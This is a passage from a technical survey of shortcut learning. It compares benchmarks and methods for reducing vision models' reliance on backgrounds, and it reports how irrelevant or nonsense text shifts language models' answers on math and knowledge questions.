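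PURGE-M carries a risk similar to that of the SpuriVerse fine-tuning. In its training data, the cue appears only when the object is absent, so a model could learn to treat the cue as a sign of absence and fail on the most ordinary photographs, those with both the object and the cue. The researchers left such photographs out of training but included them in the test, along with photographs that had neither. Worst-group accuracy over the four combinations rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Complete reversal of the shortcut would have brought it close to zero, so the models did not simply learn the opposite shortcut, though they still made errors on about 40% of the worst group.

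Causal-HalBench scores also improved. For Qwen3.5-9B, CAC fell from 5.1 to 3.2 points, AAC from 1.7 to 0.6, and CHR from 11.6% to 4.3%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, CAC fell from 3.5 points to 0.7. Both Causal-HalBench and most of the unlearning data come from COCO, so these results provide little evidence about other kinds of pictures.

Some of the improvement may come from practice with yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-VL-8B had an F1 score of 79.4 on POPE before unlearning, but Li and colleagues measured 98 for the same model on their 50 POPE questions. Although the samples differ, a gap this large suggests that the unlearning study started from an unusually low baseline.

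Unlearning appears to have small side effects in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*. On 4,000 POPE questions, it corrected 940 of LLaVA's answers and made 12 correct answers wrong. Across the study's tests, the answers that became wrong mostly concerned small, distant or hidden objects, for which the surroundings are most useful. However, POPE is a test of hallucination, and the study did not repeat the check on the broad mix of ordinary questions that revealed the side effects of fine-tuning on SpuriVerse.

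### Results for newer models

Published results on SpuriVerse and Causal-HalBench do not appear to cover the leading closed models of 2026. The strongest models with SpuriVerse scores are o3 and o4-mini, both from 2025, and the newest model with Causal-HalBench scores is the small Qwen3.5-9B. The error rates above may therefore be out of date.

The closest substitute is a test in *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) with 124 generated scenes, each containing an unusual object and missing an expected one that an editor has removed. GPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 85.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 88.5%, while the best open model reached 74.4%. But six of the ten questions about each scene begin with a leading statement, for example that the user is certain a visible object is not there, so the totals mix the influence of the scene with that of the user's claim.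 With a neutral question and a close crop, the three closed models still missed the unusual object 7 to 13% of the time, so the wider scene cannot explain all of their misses.

In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models with questions about several pictures at once. For some questions, they chose objects that were absent but often appear in the COCO image dataset with the objects shown, such as a frying pan in a kitchen without one. GPT-5 scored 63.1% overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4%. These scores also cover counting objects, judging their positions and finding the right picture among as many as ten, so they do not show how many errors came from misleading scenes.

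## Methods that reduce dependence on the background

Engineers can act on background dependence at four points: in the training pictures, in the loss that training minimizes, in the features a model computes, and in the way they use the finished model. Researchers compare many of these remedies on Waterbirds, a collection introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each picture shows a bird cut from one photograph and pasted onto a scene from another, and the model must decide whether it is a waterbird or a landbird. The training set has 4,795 pictures:

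| | Land behind the bird | Water behind the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures and wrong on every picture in the two minority groups. A pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training does better, but still classifies only about 75% of its worst group correctly. Every Waterbirds picture is a composite, so the test pictures resemble those used by methods that train on pasted pictures, and these methods' scores may overstate how well they work on natural photographs.

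### Changing the training pictures

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes breaking a correlation in the training data by deleting the spurious features or adding examples that balance them. Xiao and colleagues broke the correlation between objects and backgrounds by training a network on Mixed-Rand, the version of ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds. This network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original photographs when tested on Mixed-Rand, and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next, where all the backgrounds for a class come from one particular wrong class. It scored 15% on backgrounds alone, barely above the 11% expected from guessing.

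As with fine-tuning on SpuriVerse, the network became less accurate on ordinary pictures. Other figures from the study suggest a drop of at least about 11 points. The ResNet-50 trained on original photographs scored 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so if the comparison used that network, the new one scored about 71%. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test versions that contain the object, so it scored at most about 75% on the originals, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training. The loss of useful scenery may not explain the whole drop, because the training included only cut-outs and no unaltered photographs, and the outlining program sometimes trims the object.

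Mixed-Rand training also needs an outline of the object in every training picture. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduced that work with a method they call AutoBackSwap:

1. A person divides a few hundred training pictures into a 16 by 16 grid and marks which squares contain the object. For Waterbirds, 287 pictures were enough.
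2. A small network learns from these to find the object, and then does so in all the training pictures.
3. An image generator fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
4. During training, the program keeps pasting randomly chosen objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, after resizing, shifting and rotating the objects. The classifier learns only from these composites.

The trained classifier works on whole pictures and takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. AutoBackSwap also works when no training picture breaks the correlation between object and background. Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 minority pictures from the Waterbirds training set and trained a ResNet-50 on the rest. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training and 92.2% with AutoBackSwap. The next best method, which used exact outlines of every bird, reached 79.1%.

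Filling the holes with the picture's average color instead of generated scenery lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Marking too many squares as part of the bird also did little harm, but marking only the squares that the bird filled completely lowered accuracy sharply, presumably because the cut-outs then lacked beaks, feet and tails. The gains were less even on Spawrious, a collection of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In its hardest setting, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3%, but an unmodified CLIP model scored 79.9%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this is because CLIP had already been trained on many pictures of dogs.

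General-purpose augmentation cannot replace a background swap. When Roder and Schweighofer used a mixture of common techniques that blend pictures, exchange patches between them and alter their colors, worst-group accuracy without minority pictures fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that mixing pictures in this way strengthens the bias towards the background. This is plausible for CutMix, which exchanges patches, because a patch that shows only scenery still adds a share of its original picture's label to the new picture.

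### Giving rare combinations more weight

Instead of making new pictures, an engineer can make the existing exceptions count for more. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all pictures, and the 56 waterbirds on land contribute only 1.2% of the pictures in that average. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

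minimize over θ: max over *g* of *L*_g(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and *L*_g is the average loss on group *g*. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on both majority groups, 1.0 on landbirds over water and 2.0 on waterbirds over land. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, 0.16, to which the minority groups add little. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, 2.0, so it concentrates on the 56 waterbirds over land until another group's loss is higher.

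Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO alone fails in large networks. These networks can fit every training picture, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups, including those they will misclassify in the test. To prevent the network from fitting everything, they combined Group DRO with either an unusually strong penalty on large weights or early stopping. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high. The method needs a group label for every training picture, so somebody must first identify the shortcut and record which pictures contain it.

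Just Train Twice (2021) uses a model's mistakes in place of group labels on the training pictures. An engineer trains one network briefly, collects the training pictures it gets wrong, and trains a second network in which those pictures count for more. Most of these should be minority pictures, but some will show birds that are hard to recognize for other reasons. Engineers still use validation pictures with group labels to choose the settings.

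Last-layer retraining takes less computation. After ordinary training, the engineer freezes every layer except the last and retrains that one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. This relies on the assumption that the network has already learned the object's features.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives evidence on when that assumption holds, using a variant that retrains the last layer on edited pictures instead of a balanced set. In a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on a version of Waterbirds, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In a smaller network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four artificial shortcuts in the pictures, retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network. The smaller network had never learned to represent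 the animals well, so a new final layer had few useful features to draw on.

The Waterbirds scores listed in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* are 89.9% for Group DRO and 91.8% for last-layer retraining. Two sets of reruns from 2026 gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Alavi | Roder and Schweighofer | Roder and Schweighofer, no minority pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 74.9% | 33.4% |
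| Group DRO | 86.3% | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | not tested | about 93% | 92.2% |

The reruns probably put Group DRO at a disadvantage. Group DRO depends on strong regularization or a well-chosen early stop, but Alavi always used the network from the end of training, and Roder and Schweighofer chose the stopping point by ordinary accuracy. A more basic limit is that reweighting can strengthen the influence of exceptions but cannot supply missing ones. Without exceptions, both reweighting methods did worse than ordinary training (last column).

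### Training background-invariant features

A model that ignores the background before it is adapted to a particular task would not need exceptions in that task's data. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, try to build such a model from the image encoder of CLIP or its relative SigLIP 2. They start from the observation that these encoders represent a scene roughly as a sum. If **v**ₒ and **v**_b are the features of an object alone and a background alone, the features of the combined picture point in nearly the same direction as **v**ₒ + **v**_b. Over 300,000 composites, the average cosine between the combined features and this sum was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. The comparison is only suggestive, because these encoders give all natural pictures somewhat similar features, which raises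 any cosine.

If features do add up, averaging can remove the background. The method, background-invariant anchor pre-training, has two phases:

1. It pastes one object onto *K* random backgrounds and averages the features that a frozen copy of the encoder gives these pictures. The average is approximately **v**ₒ plus the mean of all backgrounds, which is the same for every class and so gives no clue to the label. This average is the object's anchor.
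2. It then trains the encoder to give the object's anchor as its output whatever the background. The loss is 1 minus the cosine between the encoder's output and the anchor.

Zaazou and Thomas then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features, using a Waterbirds training set with no minority-group images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 24.5% to 91.8% with CLIP and from 21.9% to 92.7% with SigLIP 2. As a control, they trained the original encoders on the same composites using standard class-label training. The control reached 71.4% and 76.8%, so a large part of the gain comes from exposure to varied backgrounds, and the anchors add another 16 to 20 points.

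When the experimenters replaced the anchors with one random direction per class, the encoder still scored 90.2% on composites like those in its training, but only 11.7% on a test with real photographs. The original anchors evidently preserve what the encoder had already learned about objects.

The Waterbirds scores should be read with some caution, because the composites for pre-training came from the same collections of birds and scenes as Waterbirds. The encoder had already seen waterbirds pasted onto land, although the classifier's training data contained none. Natural photographs are a better test. On two pairs of similar bird species from CounterAnimal, where each species had only one kind of background during training, the method raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoders. It also raised accuracy by 30 points on cars and trucks, though the pre-training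 pictures included no trucks.

Pre-training needs cut-out objects, but 50 were enough to come within 3 points of the result with about 5,000, as long as each appeared on many backgrounds. Cutting objects out with boxes instead of exact outlines lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%. The encoder also loses some of its ability to recognize backgrounds, so it is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the setting. The method cannot help when the misleading feature is part of the object, such as the face in a test of hair color.

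How much these methods can help depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods that try to separate the object's features from those of the shortcut. On altered handwritten digits, the methods brought no substantial improvement when up to 85% of the training images with the shortcut had the matching label, but they brought clear gains at 95%. Results on chest X-rays were less consistent.

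### Classifying each object alone

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* presents Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks (OCCAM), a method that requires no training. A segmentation model outlines everything in the picture. OCCAM places each segment on a grey background, crops and enlarges it, and passes it to a classifier such as CLIP. OCCAM must then identify which segment is the labelled object.

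The researchers compared two ways of choosing. One picks the segment about which five CLIP models are least uncertain. The other picks the segment that gets the highest probability for the correct label, which nobody could do in practice. They included it to separate errors in choosing the segment from errors in recognizing it. These are the results for a large CLIP model:

| Test | Whole picture | Segment chosen by certainty | Segment chosen with the correct label |
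|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

Without the correct label, the gain on Waterbirds shrinks from 12 points to 3, and on Mixed-Rand the method does worse than CLIP applied to the whole picture. The last column may also overstate the method's accuracy, because only one segment has to give the right label. On a task with two labels, if each of a picture's five segments independently had a 50% chance of giving the right label, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. However, the researchers found that using the correct label to choose a segment closely approximates classifying the true object.

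The two ways of choosing a segment score about equally on a standard measure of how well they separate objects from backgrounds, but they differ in accuracy. This is probably because a method scores well on the measure if it ranks most objects above most backgrounds. To label a picture correctly, it must rank the right segment above all the others in that picture, some of which may also be real objects.

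OCCAM also provides a check on CounterAnimal. CLIP's accuracy on whole pictures was 15.0 points lower for the counter photographs than for the common ones. When only the animal was shown, on a grey background, the drop was still 8.5 points, or 8.8 when the method chose the segment by certainty. More than half of the drop remains without the scenery, so many of the counter photographs probably show animals that are harder to recognize against any background.

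The other 6.5 points are not a clean measure of context leakage either, because OCCAM enlarges the animal as well as removing the scenery. Enlarging it would help most if the animals are smaller in the counter photographs. A variant that keeps the whole picture and only marks the animal's location reduced the drop much less, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That variant changes neither the animal's size nor the background, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

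### Keeping the background as evidence

All the methods so far try to suppress the background. Janouskova and colleagues object that this discards useful evidence, and their alternative, robust context-aware recognition, keeps both an object-only prediction and a prediction from the whole picture:

1. A detector proposes boxes that may contain an object and gives each an objectness score *w*, which measures how much the contents look like a complete object of any kind.
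2. A classifier labels each box and the whole picture. Its confidence is *p*_k for box *k* and *p*_full for the whole picture.
3. The method selects the box with the largest *w*_k*p*_k. It uses that box's label if *w*_k*p*_k is greater than *w*₁*p*_full, where *w*₁ is the highest objectness score in the picture. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole picture.

If the selected box also has the highest objectness, the weights cancel and the method uses the more confident prediction. This resolves both earlier CLIP examples, because CLIP's confidence was higher for the car in the whole picture and for the apple in the crop.

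Janouskova and colleagues tested this on a small ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and on SigLIP 2, without further training:

| Test | ConvNeXt, whole | ConvNeXt, box | ConvNeXt, combined | SigLIP 2, whole | SigLIP 2, box | SigLIP 2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| CounterAnimal, common | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
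| CounterAnimal, counter | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |

Hard ImageNet contains classes that are strongly linked to their surroundings, and using only the box there lowers SigLIP 2's accuracy by 17 points. Combining the predictions recovers nearly all of that loss, and on most of the other tests it matches or beats the better of the two. On ordinary ImageNet, it improves on the whole picture by at most 1 point, and Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come simply from combining two predictions.

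Much of the improvement on unusual pictures may not come from finding the object. In a control, the researchers cropped every picture to its center. This raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 37.5% on ObjectNet and 76.7% on the counter photographs, nearly as high as with the box. A center crop removes some background but also enlarges whatever is in the middle, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. On ImageNet-A, the center crop reached only 13.8%, so locating the object clearly helped there.

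The combination works badly when the whole-picture model is confidently wrong. After training on Spawrious, ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole pictures with changed backgrounds and 94.3% on boxes, but only 83.0% with the two combined. For mushrooms, by contrast, the habitat helps to identify the species, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.0% with boxes but rose to 48.2% with the combination. The better approach therefore depends on whether the links between objects and scenes will hold where the model is used, which a confidence score from a model trained on the old links cannot show.

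The need to find the right object also limits this method. On Hard ImageNet, the combined prediction was more accurate than the prediction from the whole image once the researchers specified which object to detect, which again requires the correct label.

### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, but real photographs contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) introduced UrbanCars, a test with two shortcuts. The model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The background is a street or a country road, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, stands beside the car. In training, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures.

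The table shows how many points accuracy fell, compared with pictures like those in training, when one or both cues were misleading:

| Training method | Background misleading | Second object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, second-object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
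| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for only one cue, Group DRO reduced the harm from that cue but more than doubled the harm from the other. Li and colleagues compared this to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Just Train Twice had a similar problem, and which cue's harm it reduced depended on when the first network stopped training. After one pass through the data, 82.6% of that network's answers matched the background. After two passes, only about 71% did, and about as many matched the second object. The exceptions that the network got wrong therefore changed as training continued.

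Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, such as one with a swapped background. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The method does not need shortcut labels for individual pictures, but someone must list the shortcuts beforehand and have a way to alter each one.

The same study found an unexpected shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding a similar watermark to every test photograph lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Li and colleagues report that training on swapped backgrounds made the watermark problem worse, but the evidence is weak. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points after this training, compared with 30 points without it, a difference of only three of ImageNet's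 50 test photographs of cartons. The watermark's effect across all classes did not increase.

Alavi offers an explanation for the pattern in UrbanCars that does not require a model to rely more on the remaining shortcut. In a simple linear model, the evidence from the object and from each cue adds up, as in the log-odds sum. Suppose the car contributes 1 point towards the right answer, the background 3 points for or against it, and the second object 2 points for or against it:

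| Group | Before removing the background's influence | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second object misleads | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, correct | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong |
| Both mislead | 1 − 3 − 2 = −4, wrong | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong |

The second object's influence has not changed, but it now causes an error because the background no longer outweighs it. Alavi proved that in this model, removing the influence of more shortcuts can harm individual groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. Every group is classified correctly once the evidence from the object being classified exceeds the combined evidence of the remaining shortcuts, so removing every shortcut is not always necessary.

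Alavi then added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Training on swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The UrbanCars results also fit this account. Li and colleagues tested four methods with labels for only one of the two cues. In all eight combinations of method and labeled cue, accuracy rose where both cues were misleading and fell where only the unlabeled cue was misleading. These results do not rule out that some methods also increase a model's use of the remaining cue.

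Fixing only the background should therefore improve the worst case, but perhaps at the risk of more errors in the combinations that occur most often in use. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) answers the objection differently, attributing the problem mainly to not identifying every shortcut or not marking where it appears. Alavi's results support this, since the harm disappeared when training covered both shortcuts, but identifying them all may be the hardest part.

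### Shortcuts nobody has named

The methods differ in how much someone must know about the shortcut before using them:

| Method | What it needs | Does it need exceptions in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Rand training | An outline of the object in every training picture | No |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough outlines in a few hundred pictures | No |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training picture | Yes |
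| Just Train Twice | Group labels for validation pictures | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set with equal groups | Yes |
| Background-invariant pre-training | At least 50 or so cut-out objects | No |
| OCCAM | A segmentation model and a way to choose the object | No |
| Robust context-aware recognition | An object detector | No |
| Last Layer Ensemble | A list of shortcuts and a way to alter each one | No |

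Methods that separate the object from its surroundings can remove a background cue without anyone having to identify it as grass, sand or a railway track. They do not remove misleading features on the object, such as a watermark across it. Group-based methods can handle both kinds of cue, but only after someone has identified them. Just Train Twice comes closest to avoiding this requirement, but its settings depend on labeled validation pictures, and in UrbanCars it reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on the other.

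No method can identify from the training data alone which feature causes the label, because two accounts of the cause can fit the same data, as with the stars and moons. A method therefore needs extra information, such as new pictures, a person's judgment or another model's general knowledge.

Alavi used other models to look for the shortcuts a classifier relies on. One model captions the pictures that the classifier gets wrong and those it gets right most confidently, and another uses the differences between the captions to list suspected shortcuts. The program then edits pictures to add or remove each suspected shortcut, measures how much the classifier's score changes, and retrains the classifier on edited pictures for the shortcuts that matter. This method correctly identified the background in Waterbirds, both cues in UrbanCars, and gender in a test of hair color classification.

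The shortcuts were harder to repair than to identify. Exact edits were possible on Waterbirds and UrbanCars because both datasets are built from separately stored parts. With these edits, worst-group accuracy was 93.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.1% for ordinary training, and 94.1% on UrbanCars, compared with 20.0%. With edits from an image generator, it reached only 80.0% on Waterbirds and 72.0% on UrbanCars, and it did not improve on the hair-color test. Only 14 to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background.

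Edits that damage the object can be worse than edits that do nothing. Alavi deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other kind in 5% of the edited pictures but kept the old label. When training covered the background but not the watermark, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. People therefore need to inspect a sample of automatic edits before training on them.

Averaging the predictions of several networks requires no knowledge of the shortcut, but its benefit is limited. In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits placed on small photographs, with a different set of backgrounds for each digit, then tested them with the sets swapped between digits. With eight backgrounds per digit, averaging eight networks raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With four backgrounds, which made the shortcut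 easier to learn, accuracy rose only from 37.5% to 42.1%. Networks that all learn the same shortcut make the same mistakes, so averaging cannot remove them.

A counterfactual test can also miss shortcuts when a model relies on several at once. When Alavi put eight shortcuts in the same pictures, changing one rarely changed the model's label, because the other seven still favored the original one. A search that counted changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the classifier's score found all eight. A model may therefore still rely on the background even if swapping only the background leaves its label unchanged.

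## Irrelevant text that changes a language model's answer

The background swap has a close counterpart for language models, in which the question replaces the object and the surrounding text replaces the background. This text is task-irrelevant context if it has no bearing on the correct answer. If the model's answer changes when only this text changes, the model meets the sensitivity condition for context leakage.

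Text makes the test cleaner in one respect, because an experimenter can change the surrounding text and keep the question identical, without the cut edges or repainted scenery of an edited image. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so its answer may differ between two tries with the same prompt. The direction condition is also harder to check, because few companies publish their training text.

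### One extra sentence in a math problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early controlled test, now mostly of historical interest because its models are long outdated. It added one sentence that did not affect the answer to each of 100 school math problems. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if an $8 bar lasts her two months. The added sentence was about her neighbor, who buys shampoo every 10 months. In one attempt, the model's solution had Maria buying soap every 10 months and gave $960 instead of $48.

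With one worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with irrelevant text added. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added text was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic.

Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only problems that at least one prompting method had solved in the original wording, so almost any change could lower the score. On the larger set these problems came from, the same model and prompt scored only 60%. But this selection cannot explain why the topic of the added sentence mattered so much.

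Shi and colleagues also report that the model solved only 6% of the problems every time, whichever irrelevant sentence they added. This is a very strict standard because their sample has about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 for only 13% of problems.

The test meets the irrelevance and sensitivity conditions. It may also meet the direction condition, because school math problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model could learn the shortcut of using every number. Consistent with this, Codex's accuracy rose to 76.8% when the worked example contained an irrelevant sentence. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, also found that training on problems with strong distractors made models more accurate, even on problems unlike those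 in training. But telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy about as much, to 77.8%, and neither study measured how often irrelevant numbers appeared in the models' original training data.

### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight much newer models with text that has no meaning at all. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed any that were real words, and joined them into ten texts. Each text was 10,000 tokens long, or about 21,000 characters. (Tokens are the short pieces into which a language model divides text.) They placed these texts before questions from four benchmarks:

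- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from many fields
- SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions

The researchers used up to 500 questions from each benchmark. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice after each of the ten texts. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or, if that wasn't possible, set it to the lowest level.

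For question *i*, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the nonsense minus the share without it. The researchers then calculate two measures over all *N* questions:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / *N*

worst-tail loss = the average drop among the 10% of questions that lost the most

Instability counts gains and losses alike, so they cannot cancel out as they do in average accuracy. Suppose a model answers five questions as follows:

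| Question | Correct without nonsense | Correct with nonsense | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | −80 |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 30% | 80% | +50 |
| 5 | 0% | 30% | +30 |
| Average | 56% | 56% | 0 |

Average accuracy stays at 56%, although the usual answer to question 1 changes from right to wrong and the usual answer to question 4 changes from wrong to right. Instability is (80 + 0 + 0 + 50 + 30)/5 = 32 points. With five questions, the worst 10% rounds up to one question, so the worst-tail loss is 80 points.

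These are the results on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for chance:

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in average | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
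| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case, because its average accuracy did not change even though it lost almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models without reasoning. Across the four benchmarks, its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, its instability was at most 4.9 points, and its loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions was at most 12.2 points.

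The largest instability and the largest worst-tail loss both occurred on GPQA-Diamond, though in different models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an instability of 13.6 points, but its average accuracy also rose by 8.5 points, so the average did not hide most of this change. Mistral Large 3 is a better example of a hidden loss because its average accuracy fell by only 3.0 points while its worst-tail loss was 53.2 points.

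The researchers used another model to classify the errors behind GPT-5.4's largest changes. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared with the nonsense were slips in calculation. Of the errors that disappeared, 37% were slips in calculation, and in another 21% the model had solved a different problem from the one asked.

### Separating real changes from chance

Both measures would be above zero even if the nonsense had no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the added text. Its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers would still differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Taking the absolute value counts these chance differences as instability, whichever direction they go, and picking the worst 10% of questions selects those with the largest chance differences.

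To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times using only the answers given without nonsense. Each time, they drew one set of answers to represent the normal condition and others to represent the nonsense condition, then calculated both measures. They subtracted the average simulated values from the observed ones. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced the worst-tail loss from 20.6 points to 10.0, so about half of the apparent loss was due to chance. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA-Diamond, it reduced the loss from 65.3 points to 53.2.

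Subtraction is only a rough correction, so the researchers also used half of the answers to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. The loss measured this way was 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3. This method gave a higher figure than subtraction did in nearly every case, so the reported losses are probably not exaggerated by chance.

Even 10 tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail loss kept growing as the text lengthened from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100. Longer texts also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A short test is therefore a poor guide to which answers a long document will change.

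Reasoning removes much of the effect. A low level of reasoning sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4, though higher levels did not consistently reduce the worst-tail loss further. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its worst-tail loss from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the problem for people who use these models with reasoning on.

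### Each model fails on different questions

The nonsense affected largely different questions in each model. Between pairs of models, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified. On MMLU-Pro, the lists of the worst-affected tenth of questions overlapped only slightly more than random lists would. This suggests that the nonsense did not trigger a shortcut that all the models had learned, which would be expected to change their answers to the same questions.

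Measurement noise does not explain this result. When the researchers split each model's answers into two halves, the changes in one half had an average correlation of 0.73 with the changes in the other on MMLU-Pro, so each model has a stable set of sensitive questions. With measurements this reliable, noise would have lowered a true correlation of 0.30 between two models to no less than 0.22.

By contrast, all 35 image classifiers tested in *How Far Is Too Far?* lost accuracy as the object and scene became less alike. Backgrounds that were hard for one group of classifiers were also hard for another.

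The type of irrelevant text matters less than the model. When GPT-5.4 received random web pages, random real tokens or a series of unrelated questions and answers instead of nonsense, the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions correlated at 0.37 on average between types of text. Questions on which a model was already uncertain tended to change more, but uncertainty did not predict whether the answer would improve. This suggests that added text affects answers that were already close to changing, in a direction that depends on the model.

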